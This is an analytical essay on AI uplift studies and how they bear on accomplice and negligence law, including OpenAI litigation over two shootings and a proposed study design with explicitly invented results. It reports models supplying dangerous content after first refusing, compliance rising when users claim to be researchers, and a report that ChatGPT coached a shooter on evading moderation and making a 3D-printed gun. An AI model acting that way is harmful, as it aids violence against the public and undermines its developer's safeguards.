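A gain passes the test if it is statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures and is at least 10% of the scale (ten percentage points on a measure that runs from 0% to 100%). Uplift is material if the gain on at least one measure passes both for creating plans and for revising them.

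Under a ten-point minimum, a model that raised the estimated chance of success from 2% to 8% would not make a material difference, even though success would be four times as likely. A rise from 50% to 60% could be material, although success would be only 1.2 times as likely. For weapons that could kill hundreds of people, where success is normally very unlikely, the first increase may be more worrying. It could also be a material contribution under California's law, which has no ten-point minimum.

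Amazon reported material uplift only in the radiological domain, but it found that the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains. Its threshold for this finding was that experts gave that rating to at least 10% of the plans made with the model. They gave it to 69% of chemical plans, 68% of radiological plans, 26% of nuclear plans and 19% of biological plans. In the three domains other than radiological, people received instruction that experts rated highly, but their plans did not improve enough to pass the test for material uplift. This is good evidence for treating "expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute" as separate requirements, as the state laws do. The instruction ratings do not compare the model with web search, so they cannot show that the same quality of help was unavailable elsewhere.

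Amazon also checked whether the plans were reliable enough to work, and again only the radiological plans passed on both measures. It set each domain's threshold at the share of known past plots in which attackers released the agent, which was about 55% for chemical plots and 7% (3 of 42) for radiological ones. Experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering the weapon and the chemical plans 11%, so the chemical plans would also have passed that part of the check under the radiological threshold. This method sets a lower threshold for domains in which past attackers usually failed, which is an odd way to measure reliability.

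### Did the radiological result meet Amazon's own rule?

The paper's results table marks the radiological domain as passing the test for material uplift, which required the model to help people both create plans and revise them. However, the text reports significant radiological gains only for creating plans, so it supports only one of the two requirements. The recommendations that follow also address only why the model helped people create plans.

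Other results in the paper give some reason for doubt. Technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 28% for radiological plans created with the model, but 17% for those revised with it. The rule concerns the change from each person's first draft, however, and a plan that ends at 17% may have started much lower. But the paper also notes that in at least one unnamed domain, creation and revision showed significant changes in opposite directions. Until Amazon reports the radiological gain from revision, it is safest to say that the paper shows significant uplift in creating plans and asserts, but does not demonstrate, material uplift under the full rule.

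A separate weakness of the revision comparison is that nobody revised a plan without the model. People in the first group had four more hours on the second day, and some would have improved their plans using web search alone. The comparison includes that improvement in the model's effect, so it probably overstates how much the model helped with revision.

Requiring both kinds of help also makes Amazon's test harder to meet than accomplice law in one respect. Someone who designs a burglary from scratch has helped the burglar, even if he could not have improved a plan the burglar already had. Amazon's rule lowers the risk of a false alarm, but a model that was very good at only one of the two would pass as safe. Amazon did not take that risk with the radiological results. It changed the model's training and filters to address them, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

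The study came closer than the others to the question of directed help, because every participant was planning a specific attack. It produced 6,829 conversations, which could show how closely the answers followed each plan. But the paper's measure of instruction relies mostly on keywords. A conversation qualified if one answer contained both an instructional term, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram", so a general explanation could qualify as easily as advice tailored to the participant's target.

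### A terrorism benchmark with no participants

Most of this research concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although terrorists far more often use guns, knives and ordinary explosives. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a July press release, announced a benchmark for these and other terrorist uses of AI. The nonprofit sent almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the requests, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

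No one tried to use the answers, so "a third of responses" is not a success rate and cannot be converted into a relative risk. Two of the 27 models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raised the average. On the other hand, the benchmark covered only 26 of the 151 uses of AI that the organization had identified, and it did not allow follow-up questions, which might have drawn out more information.

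The benchmark at least addresses availability directly. *Guardrails Under Test*, a counterterrorism journal article on the pilot, explains that software ran equivalent web searches for a prompt and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. This resembles the comparison California's public-information exception calls for. The result depends on the software searching as well as a person would, because a poor search would make the model look more useful than it is.

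The benchmark also varied the user's stated purpose, which the human trials did not do. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a wish to cause harm, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same technical content. Because a declared purpose is not a specific plan, the test does not show whether the answers fitted a particular crime.

### The studies against the four legal questions

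Directed help is the largest gap in the table. Comparisons between models are also rare. Anthropic's protocol trial included an earlier Claude model, but no study here used a rival company's model as the baseline. As a result, none shows what an attacker would lose if one company withdrew its product. Retesting people after taking the model away would help distinguish teaching from advice, but the laboratory trials did not do this.

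| Study | How much help? | Available elsewhere? | Aimed at a particular crime? | Skill or information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | No significant gain in the viability of plans | Compared with web search | Not measured | Written plans only |
| OpenAI, 2024 | At most a mild gain | Compared with web search | Not measured | Written work only |
| Anthropic, planning trial, 2025 | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, in very small groups | Compared with basic internet resources | Not measured | Written plans only |
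| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Too small to tell | Compared with the internet | Not measured | Hands-on skill, with some help from staff |
| Hong and colleagues | No clear gain in completing the core tasks, but more progress through the steps | Compared with the internet without AI | Not measured | Hands-on skill |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Compared with web search; no gain on the task where everyone had the key paper | Not measured | Information, including written troubleshooting |
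| Anthropic, protocol trial, 2026 | Fewer critical failures, but no workable protocol | Compared with six people using the internet | Not measured | Written instructions only |
| Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* | Material uplift reported for radiological plans only | Compared with web search | Participants planned assigned attacks, but the paper does not measure how closely answers fitted them | Written plans only |
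| Tech Against Terrorism | About a third of responses judged useful; no effect on people measured | Compared with automated web searches | Varied the user's stated purpose, not the fit to a plan | Information only |

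## How are these standards used against AI companies, and could an evaluation become evidence?

Prosecutors and victims have begun to apply these standards to OpenAI after two shootings, one in Florida and one in Canada. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether the company was liable for either. An uplift evaluation could help a court decide whether a company should have foreseen a kind of misuse, and how much its model adds to what people can do without it. It could not show that anyone at the company knew what a particular user was planning, and proving that knowledge is the central difficulty for the accomplice claims.

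### Florida's criminal investigation

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty. A year later, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's ChatGPT conversations, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier relies on accomplice law in his criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), anyone in Florida who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

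That comparison leaves out the mental state. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen and must have said or done something that assisted it. A person who answered the same questions without wanting anyone shot would not be guilty of murder. Prosecutors would have to find that people at OpenAI had that intent. Uthmeier has admitted that the possible criminality of a language model is "uncharted territory", as Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports.

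The state's subpoena demands OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others and on reporting crimes to the police, along with organization charts and lists of employees. The published list of demands doesn't include tests of what ChatGPT can do. That makes sense for an accomplice case, because records of how staff handled threats are much better evidence of what they knew and wanted than a test score would be.

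### Florida's civil suit

On June 1, 2026, Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. None of the counts requires proof that OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability for a defective design depends on how dangerous the product is, and can apply even if the company was careful.

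Safety testing is a large part of Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's case against OpenAI. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, that it replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The state treats the shortened testing as negligence and OpenAI's assurances about testing as deception. Under the deception theory, a company could be liable for overstating the quality of its evaluations even if no evaluation caused an injury.

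In late September, Uthmeier asked the judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopts more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). This request needs different evidence from a claim for damages. Ikner's conversations can show what an old version of ChatGPT told one user, but an order about future models should depend on what those models could do. Capability evaluations would therefore be more relevant to this request than to any other part of the Florida litigation.

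### The victims' suits in Florida

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May, alleging negligence, gross negligence and defective design. Several survivors have filed their own suits. OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual responses with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage anything illegal (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

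The argument that the information was already public is the same one Terence Brown made about his discs. It is weak against a charge of helping a crime, because an accomplice is guilty even if someone else could have given the same help. It is much stronger as an argument against causation. The denial of encouragement addresses intent and resembles the inducement test in *Cox*.

In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Mall, a survivor, makes the strongest possible claim about causation, that Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack without ChatGPT. Her own account of the facts makes this hard to believe. She alleges that Ikner already had the guns when he asked about them, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate the shotgun shortly before the attack, but that the shotgun failed to fire and he used a handgun instead. If so, the advice about the shotgun probably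 led to no injuries. A student can also find out when the student union is busy without ChatGPT, by walking past it.

Joshi alleges instead that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in her husband's death, CyberScoop reports. That may not be easier to prove in Florida, where the standard jury instruction on negligence requires that the defendant's carelessness contributed substantially to the injury and that the injury would not have happened without it.

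The victims have a better causal argument based on what OpenAI failed to do. They say ChatGPT should have recognized the danger from the conversations as a whole and alerted people who could intervene. If employees had read the messages and called the police, there might have been no shooting. An uplift study has no bearing on this argument, which compares OpenAI doing nothing with OpenAI intervening. OpenAI could have been in a position to stop Ikner even if ChatGPT added nothing to his abilities.

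One legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to intervene in the FSU shooting. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss a widow's suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plan and no legal obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow, Joshi, has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

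### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI employees had read some of her messages well before the attack. 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the litigation, reports that the company flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. She later got around the ban by opening a second account.

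Victims of a school shooting and their families have sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia joined them in September, alleging that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

California courts generally hold someone liable for aiding and abetting a civil wrong only if they actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. Employees who read violent scenarios eight months before the attack may have feared that she would hurt someone, but not known of any plan. The internal recommendation, if it existed, is good evidence that they feared this, but it would be good evidence of knowledge only if it described an attack she meant to commit.

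The negligence claim requires less knowledge on OpenAI's part, because the question would be whether a reasonable company would have called the police given what it had read. But the plaintiffs must first show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty. People ordinarily have no duty to protect others from a third person's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim.

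Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn". The argument has some merit. A therapist is trained to judge patients and sees a limited number of them, and in *Tarasoff* the victim was easy to identify. A chatbot company that had to report every alarming message could send the police an enormous number of reports about people who pose no threat, such as novelists and angry teenagers. But the argument is weaker for a user whose messages employees have already reviewed and found serious enough to ban her. The company had by then made a judgment about one person, and calling the police about her would not have required it to monitor everyone.

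OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are evidence of care, but they also show that OpenAI's software repeatedly classified her requests as dangerous, which the plaintiffs can use to argue that the company should have foreseen violence. The refusal count also leaves out the answers she did get. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around OpenAI's moderation and making a 3D-printed gun. If that is accurate, the advice on evading moderation resembles the coaching that prosecutors emphasized in the Backpage case, although here it came from software.

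The plaintiffs allege that updates in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If she got help from a rival's chatbot, a court would have to decide which product, if either, contributed to the attack. Neither a study comparing ChatGPT with web search nor one comparing it with the rival could settle that question.

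These arguments may not matter in California. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses, records and public policies at stake are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A judge who agreed could dismiss the suits without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

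### What an evaluation could prove

Florida has already used one of OpenAI's publications as evidence of what the company knew. In its complaint, the state quotes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes." The state concludes from this that OpenAI has known for years that its product advises users on how best to commit dangerous acts.

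The quotation is fair evidence that OpenAI knew of a general risk. But the state used an ellipsis to omit several sentences about the training OpenAI used to make the model's answers safer, and the report later describes further measures against the problem. The warning also includes no measurement of how often GPT-4 gave such advice or whether the advice helped anyone, and it concerned an earlier model than the ones in these cases. When a company writes candidly about a weakness and its remedy, an opponent is likely to quote only the weakness.

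An uplift study would be more specific. Suppose a company finds that novices using its model complete a dangerous task three times as often as novices using web search. It releases the model unchanged, and someone later uses it to carry out that task. The company would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. If the study had found no uplift, the company could cite it as evidence of reasonable care, though the victims would question whether it had enough participants to detect any.

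| What a party has to prove | What an evaluation could contribute | What would usually be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company could foresee this kind of misuse | A result from before the attack, on a similar task | Earlier incidents of the same kind |
| The company took reasonable care | Whether it tested, how well, and how it responded | Records of the release decision |
| The model made a difference | The average size of the help, for people like the attacker | The attacker's conversations and actions |
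| The company knew of the attacker's plan | Nothing | Flagged messages and staff discussions |
| The company wanted the crime to succeed | Almost nothing | Marketing, or instructions to help criminals |

Most uplift studies don't match the crimes in the current cases, which is a serious problem for using them as evidence. They concern biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and a trial in which novices grow cells is no evidence about AI help with a shooting. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark did cover guns, but the organization announced it in July 2026, after both attacks, so it can't show what OpenAI knew before them.

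The version of the model tested also matters. Anthropic removed the safeguards from the models in its trials, which is a sensible way to find out the worst a model could do, but Ikner and Van Rootselaar used products with safeguards. A plaintiff who relied on a study of models without safeguards would be proving what an unreleased version could have done.

The hearsay rule also favors the company's opponents. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true, but the rule doesn't exclude a company's own statements when its opponent offers them. Victims could therefore introduce a company's report that its model gives large uplift, but the company could not automatically introduce its report of no uplift. It would usually need another exception or an expert witness. The judge would first have to find the expert's methods reliable,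 and the victims' lawyers could then question the expert.

### Willful blindness

A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can sometimes be treated as knowing it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it was sold without American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own product infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer that it had copied SEB's.

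The Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known of the patent. Under the Court's test, defendants are willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who should have known, or who ran a risk without looking into it, does not meet that standard.

A company that skips an uplift study because it lacks money or sees no danger is therefore not willfully blind, although it may be negligent. A company is much closer to willful blindness if its engineers warn that a model will probably help people build a weapon and its managers cancel the study to avoid a written record of the answer. Even then, the company would be blind to what the model can do, while most accomplice claims require knowledge that someone is committing or planning a crime. An order to delete alerts about violent users without reading them would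 be better evidence of willful blindness to such a crime than a decision not to run a study, however cynical.

### Discovery and privilege

If a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the parties can usually demand relevant documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, could give victims draft evaluations, internal messages about the results, and tests that OpenAI never published, which is one reason the pending motions matter so much. British Columbia's attorney general had complained that OpenAI refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A company would find it much harder to keep refusing such a request if a court ordered it to comply.

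Documents that reach a court file may also become public. OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases in federal court, to keep the quoted ChatGPT conversations secret. It cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications. In early December, Corley ruled that most of the material could be public, with narrow redactions. She noted that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy. Her ruling was about access to documents and does not indicate who will win.

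Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications that a company's employees make to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a researcher emails the company's lawyer that a model has tripled novices' success rate and asks what to do, the company can withhold the email but not the trial data, and the researcher would still have to answer questions under oath about the result.

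A related rule protects documents that a party prepares because of an expected lawsuit. After a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from a security firm and tried to keep it from customers who sued. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit. An uplift study would face the same objection, because companies run these studies to decide which safeguards a model needs, and some have publicly promised to run them. Sending the results through a lawyer would not turn them into documents prepared because of a lawsuit.

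Some companies in other industries have asked courts to recognize a privilege for candid self-criticism. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply one to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The judges thought companies had good reasons to hold such reviews even without a privilege, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. That reasoning applies less well to an AI company than to a shipowner, who pays for most accidents on board, because the victims of AI misuse are strangers who may never be able to trace the attack to the company's model.

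### Safety measures after an attack

Suppose OpenAI now introduced a system that sent every credible threat to the police within an hour. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, victims of an earlier shooting could not use the new system to prove that OpenAI had been negligent without it. Florida's courts have a similar rule. Both rules are meant to avoid discouraging safety improvements. A judge can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that such a system was impossible.

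The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If a model helps someone in February, the company discovers the dangerous capability in March and adds a filter in April, and the person attacks in May, the rule doesn't exclude evidence of the filter. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. They would exclude evidence of a filter added after an attack but might admit the uplift study that led the company to add it.

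### Does liability discourage testing?

A company that doesn't run a study has no damaging results to hand over. Whether this lowers its legal risk depends on whether courts hold companies responsible only for dangers they knew about or also for dangers they should have found.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, which would cost $5 million to fix and cause $50 million of harm if left unfixed. Testing, and fixing any flaw found, costs an average of $1.5 million. If the company is liable only for flaws it knows about, not testing costs it nothing, so a company that cares only about money won't test. If it is also liable for flaws that a reasonable test would have found, not testing costs an average of $5 million, so testing saves it money.

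American product law mostly follows the stricter approach, so a company that skips testing may still be liable. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products. Florida's complaint against OpenAI similarly lists inadequate testing as a breach of duty.

A company may still be tempted not to run uplift evaluations, because victims have to prove causation. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 1997 that makers of toxic products benefit from ignorance for this reason. If nobody has studied whether a chemical causes a disease, a sick person can rarely prove that it did, even if the maker should have done the research. The problem is somewhat smaller for AI, since outsiders can run their own uplift studies on a public model. But they can't easily study a model that the company has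 withdrawn, and they can test a version without safeguards only if the company grants access.

The incentive may also affect how companies test, even if it doesn't stop them. A manager worried about lawsuits might prefer a trial with ten participants, which will probably find nothing significant, or ask for results by phone instead of in writing. Companies kept publishing unwelcome results in 2026, such as Amazon's radiological finding and Anthropic's September judgment about chemical and biological weapons. These reports are evidence against a general retreat from testing, though outsiders wouldn't know about a study that a company quietly decided not to run.

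The state laws on frontier AI require large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, so these companies have much less to gain by not testing. But the laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a chatbot's answers about guns, so they would not have required a test of the help at issue in either shooting. They therefore do the least to curb the incentive not to test for ordinary violence, which has produced most of the litigation so far.

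### Proposals for safe harbors

Two state bills proposed safe harbors, which are rules that protect people from liability if they meet set conditions. In Illinois, a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act would have protected a developer from liability for the mass-casualty harms it covered if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defense in injury suits.

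Both proposals would reward companies for some safety work, but victims could lose compensation as a result. Under the Illinois proposal, people injured by a company's ordinary carelessness could lose their claims because the company had published a report, and a weak evaluation might earn the same protection as a good one. Certification would be better if the certifiers were strict, but developers would choose and pay them, and might choose the most lenient.

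Legislators could protect certain documents instead of granting companies immunity for their conduct. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organizations, and generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. It does not protect the patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still prove what happened. A similar law for AI would protect a team's frank discussion of why a model failed a test, but victims could still use the test data and prove that the company released the model anyway. This would address the worry about candor and harm victims less than immunity would, although lawyers would certainly argue about what counted as data and what counted as discussion.

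Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. That would make it harder for a company to benefit from ignorance, because someone else could run the study and publish it, and a company that had read the results could no longer say it didn't know.

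## What would a study built to answer the legal questions look like?

A study that addressed all four legal questions about help would need several comparison groups, a practical task as well as a written test, and a way to vary whether the user tells the model what the help is for. Nobody has published one. The design below is original, but most of its parts come from published trials and guidelines. It uses a harmless task, and its results are invented.

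### Starting from the words of a statute

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing attempt to turn legal terms into technical tests, though it concerns a different harm. It examines the laws in England and Wales and the United States on AI-generated sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent. For each legal term, Mai, Heine and colleagues describe a situation that an investigator or company might face, then ask what technical evidence would help resolve it.

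In one of these situations, police seize a device that holds an image generator but no prompts or pictures. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans generators made with the intention of producing abuse images. Showing that a generator can produce them is not enough, because many general-purpose models can too. Mai and colleagues suggest looking for signs that the generator specializes in abuse images, such as uplift and how readily it produces them compared with other content. They leave open how much specialization would prove intent, and there have been no prosecutions under the new laws to guide them.

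The paper lists research problems and doesn't offer a finished test, but it is right to start with the legal phrase and only then choose a measurement. For example, it describes a Minnesota law that prohibits services that digitally undress identifiable people, but exempts those that require the user to contribute substantial technical or artistic skill. A researcher could test that exemption with harmless image edits, by checking whether people without such skill get the result they want. A trial with volunteers could not test the intention that the UK offense requires.

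### The task and the participants

The stand-in task is a harder version of the bicycle repair. Each participant has to fit a new set of gears to a bicycle using a box of parts, some of which are the wrong size. They have six hours over two days and can try as often as they like. The task involves choosing parts, working by hand and finding out what went wrong, so a model can help at several stages.

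Each participant also gets a card describing an imaginary rider, because gears that work perfectly may still be wrong for a particular person. One card might describe a woman with a weak left hand who pulls a child trailer up a steep hill.

The researcher recruits 1,200 adults who have never worked on bicycle gears and gives them all the same short lesson in using chatbots. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researcher measures their mechanical skill and their experience with AI, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says will probably affect results most. The researcher then assigns people at random within bands of similar skill and experience, which keeps the groups comparable. Everyone earns an hourly fee and a bonus for a working bicycle, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect how people perform.

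### Comparison groups for availability

The usual advice on baselines is too vague for legal purposes. For example, the best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes uplift relative to a "status quo" such as the internet. For many people the status quo now includes a chatbot, so a single comparison group cannot represent every alternative to the model that a court might consider.

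In this design, every group may use web search. One group has nothing else, and the researcher blocks AI summaries and chatbots on its computers. Other groups also get an older model, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and keep) or the tested model. All the chatbots have the same interface, so that no group does better because its app is easier to use. Another group gets a repair guide written by the tested model but cannot ask the model questions.

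The table gives invented results for 200 people per group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. With the tested model, 40 people (20%) succeed.

| Comparison group | Legal question | Success rate without the tested model | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | What could this person have done without any AI? | 10% | 10 (3 to 17) | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.3) |
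| Older model | What did the new release add to help that was already on offer? | 13% | 7 (0 to 14) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.4) |
| Open-weight model | Could this person have got equal help if the company had withheld its model? | 18% | 2 (−6 to 10) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| The tested model's text, without questions | Did the model do more than pass on information? | 14% | 6 (−1 to 13) | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.2) |

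The comparison with web search is the most relevant to the public-information exception in the state laws, because that exception does not count what other foundation models can provide. It is also the one to use for a court that refuses to consider substitutes nobody used. The comparison with the open-weight model addresses the argument that an attacker could have switched to that model. From these results, the company could say that withholding its model might have made little difference, but it could not claim proof, because the interval extends to a ratio of 1.7.

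The researcher should also report that 18% succeeded with the open-weight model and 10% with web search alone. Otherwise a reader might take the small gap between the two models to mean that neither helps.

An open-weight model has a practical advantage over a rival company's chatbot because the researcher can keep an exact copy, while companies update hosted models without warning. Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems in their interviews, and they rate a treatment that changes during the study as the one most specific to language models. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Adding models during a trial is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell which model caused a result. A study meant as evidence about one product should use the same version throughout.

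### Measuring the amount of help

The main outcome is whether the bicycle shifts through every gear within six hours. The researcher reports the result as both a ratio and a difference. Lawyers would use the ratio to estimate the probability of causation. The difference shows how many more people in a hundred can now do the task, so it matters more for judging the size of a risk.

The study should report time separately from completion, because a model can make a task easier without helping more people finish it. In the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI raised completion of the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed were not statistically significant.

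Comparing only the people who finish can mislead. Suppose the 20 people who succeed with web search take three hours on average. With the model, 20 similar people take two hours, and another 20, who would otherwise have failed, take four. The average among finishers is three hours in both groups, so the model appears to save no time. A better measure includes everyone and counts six hours for anyone who does not finish. The averages then become 5.7 hours with web search and 5.4 hours with the model, a saving of 18 minutes per person, or about 5%.

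To measure quality, a mechanic scores every bicycle, including the unfinished ones, from 0 to 10 on safety, workmanship and how well it suits the rider. The researcher can again report a difference and a ratio, each with an interval, but the ratio deserves less weight because it depends on where the scale starts. If the groups average 4 points and 2 points, the ratio is 2. Adding one point to every score would lower the ratio to about 1.7 for the same bicycles.

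A single combined score would hide differences that matter legally, such as an hour saved for people who would have succeeded anyway.

### Varying the stated purpose

All participants know what their rider needs. In each chatbot group, the researcher randomly assigns half the participants to describe the rider in their opening message and the other half never to mention the rider. Random assignment is needed because, in ordinary transcripts, the people who choose to describe their circumstances may already be more capable.

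Coders then judge how closely each answer fits the rider. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give safe answers instead of flat refusals, offers a partial template for this. It uses one scale to classify the user's intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious, and another to rate how fully the answer serves the user's goal. The intent scale carries over easily to a study of weapons, but the answer scale would need changing, because a thorough general guide could get the top score without fitting anyone in particular.

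For the bicycle, an answer could score 0 if it would suit any rider, 1 if it chooses among standard options because of the rider, and 2 if it works out something new from the rider's details. A matching test would check the coders' judgment. Someone who has not seen the conversation would read an answer with direct mentions of the rider removed, then guess which of two rider cards belongs to the person who asked. Accuracy of about 50% would mean the answers are general, while 90% would mean the model is tailoring its help closely.

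A large rise in fit when users describe the rider would show that the model responds to a disclosed plan, as the locksmith does with the student who stays behind after class. Little fit in either half would support a company's claim that it offers everyone the same general service. Describing the rider discloses an innocent purpose, so testing how the model responds to a criminal one would take separate prompts, like those Tech Against Terrorism used.

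With only 100 people in each half of a group, the study could not reliably show whether stating the purpose changes the model's effect on success. The guidelines estimate that detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect. The main result for this part is therefore the fit of the answers.

### Separating know-how from information

Before working on the bicycle, participants take a written test on gears using their assigned tools, so the researcher can distinguish gains in information from gains in practical skill.

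Comparing the group that has the model's written guide with the group that can talk to the model measures how much being able to ask questions contributes to success at the repair. The guide covers the parts in the box and the common mistakes, but a participant whose chain keeps slipping cannot ask it for help. If the guide alone worked as well as conversation, the model's help would look more like supplying a manual than teaching. In the invented results, the group that can talk to the model does better by 6 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to 13, so conversation probably helped, but the study has not established that it did.

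*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), an experiment on changing attitudes, had a static-information group as well as groups that talked to a model, but left the static group out of its main before-and-after analysis. A study built to answer the legal questions should include the comparison between static information and talking to a model among its planned results, because it directly tests the value of troubleshooting.

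A week later everyone returns to fix a similar fault without AI, because performance with a tool can be a poor guide to what people have learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial with 69 young novice programmers. Those with AI did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, but no better on a test without AI immediately afterwards. In another trial in the review, medical students who spent a week revising orthopedics with ChatGPT scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on an unassisted exam than students who used conventional internet resources. Whether people keep a skill evidently varies by task, so the researcher has to measure it each time.

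### How many people the study needs

The number depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect. Let p₀ be the success rate with web search and p₁ the rate with the model. A standard approximation for the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

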